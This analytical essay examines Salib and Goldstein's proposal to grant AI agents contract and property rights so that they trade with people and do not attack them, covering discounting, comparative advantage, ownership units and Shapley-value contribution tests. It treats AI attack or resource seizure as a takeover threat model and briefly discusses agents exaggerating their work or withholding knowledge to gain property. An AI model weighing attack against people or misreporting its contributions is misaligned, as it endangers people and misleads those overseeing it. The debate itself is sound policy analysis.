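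Trade can benefit both sides. Suppose a seller values a good at 1 and a buyer values it at 6. If they trade at a price of 3, each ends up with 3. Without an enforceable contract, each has a reason to cheat, so they don't trade and each has only 1. Courts can enforce ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, but they couldn't enforce a promise never to attack, because a successful attack might destroy the courts. The parties can make ordinary deals repeatedly, and after 1,667 trades worth 3 to each side, each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

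This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is too optimistic, because even an endless series of shrinking gains can have a limited total. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, the total never exceeds

3 / 0.0006 = 5,000.

If the parties trade every day, this is a discount of about 20% a year, so even a fairly impatient AI might prefer peace. If they trade once a year, almost any impatience would make a one-sided attack more attractive. The payoffs are illustrative, but the argument works only if trade is frequent or very valuable.

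How the parties divide the gains also matters. Any price between 1 and 5 leaves both better off than not trading. If competition among similar agents pushed the price down to 1.25, an AI seller would need 4,000 trades to earn 5,000. The proposal doesn't require anyone to measure contributions, but AIs have to earn enough from trade to make peace worthwhile.

Peace is not certain even then, since each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights could signal that people intend to cooperate. They also cite a survey that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This is encouraging, but the studies are about trade between human societies.

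### When people have little left to sell

AIs will keep trading with people only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people still could, even if AIs became better at every job. They compare an AI to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She hires a slower accountant for $300 because she would lose $500 in fees by doing it herself. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers.

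The comparison fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. It could then gain more by taking the energy than by paying people to work. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would no longer protect people in that case, or if an AI became so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. They would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely, partly to prevent such a change in the balance of power.

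A reader of an online post about Salib and Goldstein's article *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply mentioned how manufacturing's share of the economy changed as factories became more productive. In the article, Salib and Goldstein explain that this share shrank because goods became cheaper, and that work that still needs people could similarly take a larger share of a richer economy. They consider this possible but hard to predict.

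### Why neither welfare nor past work is the test

Salib and Goldstein avoid basing rights on AI welfare because philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral claims. Some think consciousness is enough, some think the being must also feel pleasure or pain, and others think having goals could be enough. An AI's behavior is easier to observe. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people will grant AIs rights that require sacrifice out of kindness, given how people treat farm animals.

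Past work is not a condition either. In episode *44* of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked Salib which systems would qualify. Salib said that they must be at least moderately powerful and able to plan around what others will do. He agreed that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would not qualify. Filan gave programs that predict how proteins fold as another example of systems that would not, although these have contributed a great deal to biology. But a capable agent could qualify before it had finished any project.

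### Economic growth and shared property law

Salib and Goldstein also argue that rights for AIs would make people richer. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they compare an economy of owned AIs to serfdom and other systems of unfree labour. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent things, and they can't move to the jobs where they would be most useful. They are also hard to hold legally accountable, since they have no property to lose. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that the abolition of serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by between 39% and 86%.

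They accept that AIs with rights would use resources that people could otherwise have had. If AIs consumed half of everything, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If growth were 5% a year with AI rights and 3% without, this would take about 36 years. If growth with AI rights were only 4%, it would take about 72 years, so many people could live their whole lives while the policy left people worse off.

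The comparison with serfdom assumes that an AI would work less hard if someone else kept the proceeds. The models that Belotti and colleagues tested did no better when promised payment, but they could not keep any money, and the growth argument is about later systems with goals of their own. If developers can train agents to work hard without pay, the argument about effort becomes much weaker, though the argument that wages would direct AIs to the most useful jobs would remain.

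In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives a different reason to expect peace. Filan (2026) introduces him in *48*, another episode of the podcast, as chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI labs. Assadi argues that if some AIs seized people's property, every other AI would have to worry about losing its own. He points out that the other 49 US states could take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, but doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere. AIs that own things under the same laws as people would therefore have a reason to keep those laws, even if people had no useful work left to sell.

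This argument requires many AIs that can't coordinate perfectly, because a single dominant AI would have nobody to fear. History is also less reassuring than the Alaska example. The United States took land from Native Americans while settlers' property remained fairly secure. Assadi doubts that taking the land was in the country's interest, since broken treaties made other tribes less willing to negotiate, but the case still shows that a society can take one group's property without making everyone else's insecure.

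Assadi thinks wages would also give companies a commercial reason to make AIs that share their goals. If M could demand a wage, its developer would earn back its costs only if M chose to hand over some of its wages. But a developer that trained M to give away everything it earned would be in much the same financial position as one that owned M. M would have a legal right to its wages, but the developer would have determined how M used that right.

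### Who would own the earnings

If M could own its earnings, the law would have to define what M is. Filan lists several possible owners: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the weights plus the software around them, or a single conversation.

Suppose 1,000 copies of M each earn 40. If the weights are the owner, one account holds all 40,000, and a copy that did careless work has the same claim to the money as the rest. If each conversation is a separate owner, M's earnings belong to something that may stop existing when H closes the window. If the owner also includes the surrounding software, an update to one tool might create a new owner.

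Salib treats the choice of unit as a practical one. Households once held property as a unit, and a corporation can keep a contract after its staff have changed. He suggests choosing a unit that is easy to track and whose parts want similar things. This could work well for contracts, which need a party that can pay and that will still exist when payment is due. It is less helpful for deciding who deserves what. If the copy that worked with H deserves the 40, the fact that a shared account is easier to manage doesn't show that the other 999 copies deserve part of it.

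The developer will also want its training costs back. Salib told Filan that an AI might owe its creator 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had received a fixed return, perhaps 100 times what they put in. If M earned $40,000 on each project, a 15% share would give the developer $6,000. The developer would then need 100,000 projects to recover a training cost of $600 million, and 10 million to receive a hundredfold return.

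Salib suggests that an AI would rather exist with such a debt than not exist. That may be true, but many children could say the same about the cost of their upbringing, and that doesn't mean they owe their parents the money. A stronger reason for the charge is that, without it, fewer companies would train capable agents.

If M's claim to a share rests on what it deserves for its contribution, charging it for training is harder to justify, because training is also a contribution. Counted as separate contributors, M and its developer each have a Shapley value of 23.3. If the developer then took 15% of M's share to cover training, it would receive another 3.5 for work that had already earned it 23.3. The parties would have to decide whether to treat training as a contribution that earns the developer its own share or as a loan repaid from M's.

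### A threshold for rights

Suppose a law let an agent own its earnings if it contributed at least 30 to a project. M would qualify if its contribution were measured by its Shapley value of 40, but not if it were measured by the 5 it adds over a close rival. Under the second measure, M could lose its rights because another company had released a competing product.

Measurement error would make these rights even less secure. In the earlier example of one run per team, the standard error was 17. If the errors were normally distributed, M would score below 30 more than a quarter of the time even with a true value of 40. Few people would sign a long contract with a party that could lose its right to payment at the next measurement.

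A developer's view of M would depend on who kept the money:

| Who keeps M's share | Developer's income if M is part of the developer | Developer's income if M counts separately |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 40 | 46.7 |
| M | 40 | 23.3 |

If M would keep its earnings, the developer loses its reason to present M as an independent colleague and gains by calling M a tool.

The developer could also keep its agents below the threshold by dividing M into a planner, a coder and a tester that were useless without one another. Each would then have a Shapley value of 16.7, so none would qualify.

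H would have a reason to support the developer's claim that M is only a tool, because H's share falls from 60 to 53.3 when M counts separately. M might be the only party with an interest in disputing that claim. An agent that could keep money and use it for its own goals would gain by exaggerating its work, or by withholding knowledge that would let H manage without it. Under a contribution test, a false report like the one Knobel and Radziwill describe could help an agent acquire property.

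Basing rights on capability would also create bad incentives. Salib acknowledges that companies might avoid building agents that qualify, or move to countries where the agents would have no rights. Companies could also try to make their agents look less capable than they are. But a regulator could test an agent's abilities once, without working out how much it contributed to each project.

### Those who contribute little

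A contribution test would not protect anyone who adds nothing. When a new version of an AI agent can do everything the old one did, the old version's leave-one-out contribution falls to zero, however useful it was before. If the old version could suffer, its lack of economic value would not justify mistreating it.

The same principle that is meant to secure wages for AIs could weaken the claims of people whose work AIs have replaced. If an agent could replace H completely, H's contribution measured against that agent would be zero. In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, Stiefenhofer (2025) warns of mass disenfranchisement if economic participation continues to depend on human labour after AI can do the work.

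Defenders of desert can reply that contribution should decide only who gets paid. Protection from harm can rest on moral status alone, meaning that a being's interests matter for its own sake. The law protects dogs from cruelty and children from violence, regardless of what they contribute. This reply removes the worst consequence of the contribution test, but it brings back the question of which AIs have moral status, which Salib and Goldstein wanted to avoid. Legal protection can also be weak in practice, since factory farming remains legal in countries that ban cruelty to animals.

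Salib and Goldstein's own proposal leaves a similar gap. Because its argument rests on human safety, it would protect AIs that are capable enough to threaten people, but not a weak system that could suffer. They treat AI welfare as a separate question that may eventually matter morally.

A right to make contracts is also of little use to a person with nothing to sell. Windfall Trust's article proposes addressing this problem by taxing large fortunes, whether people or AIs own them, and redistributing the money.
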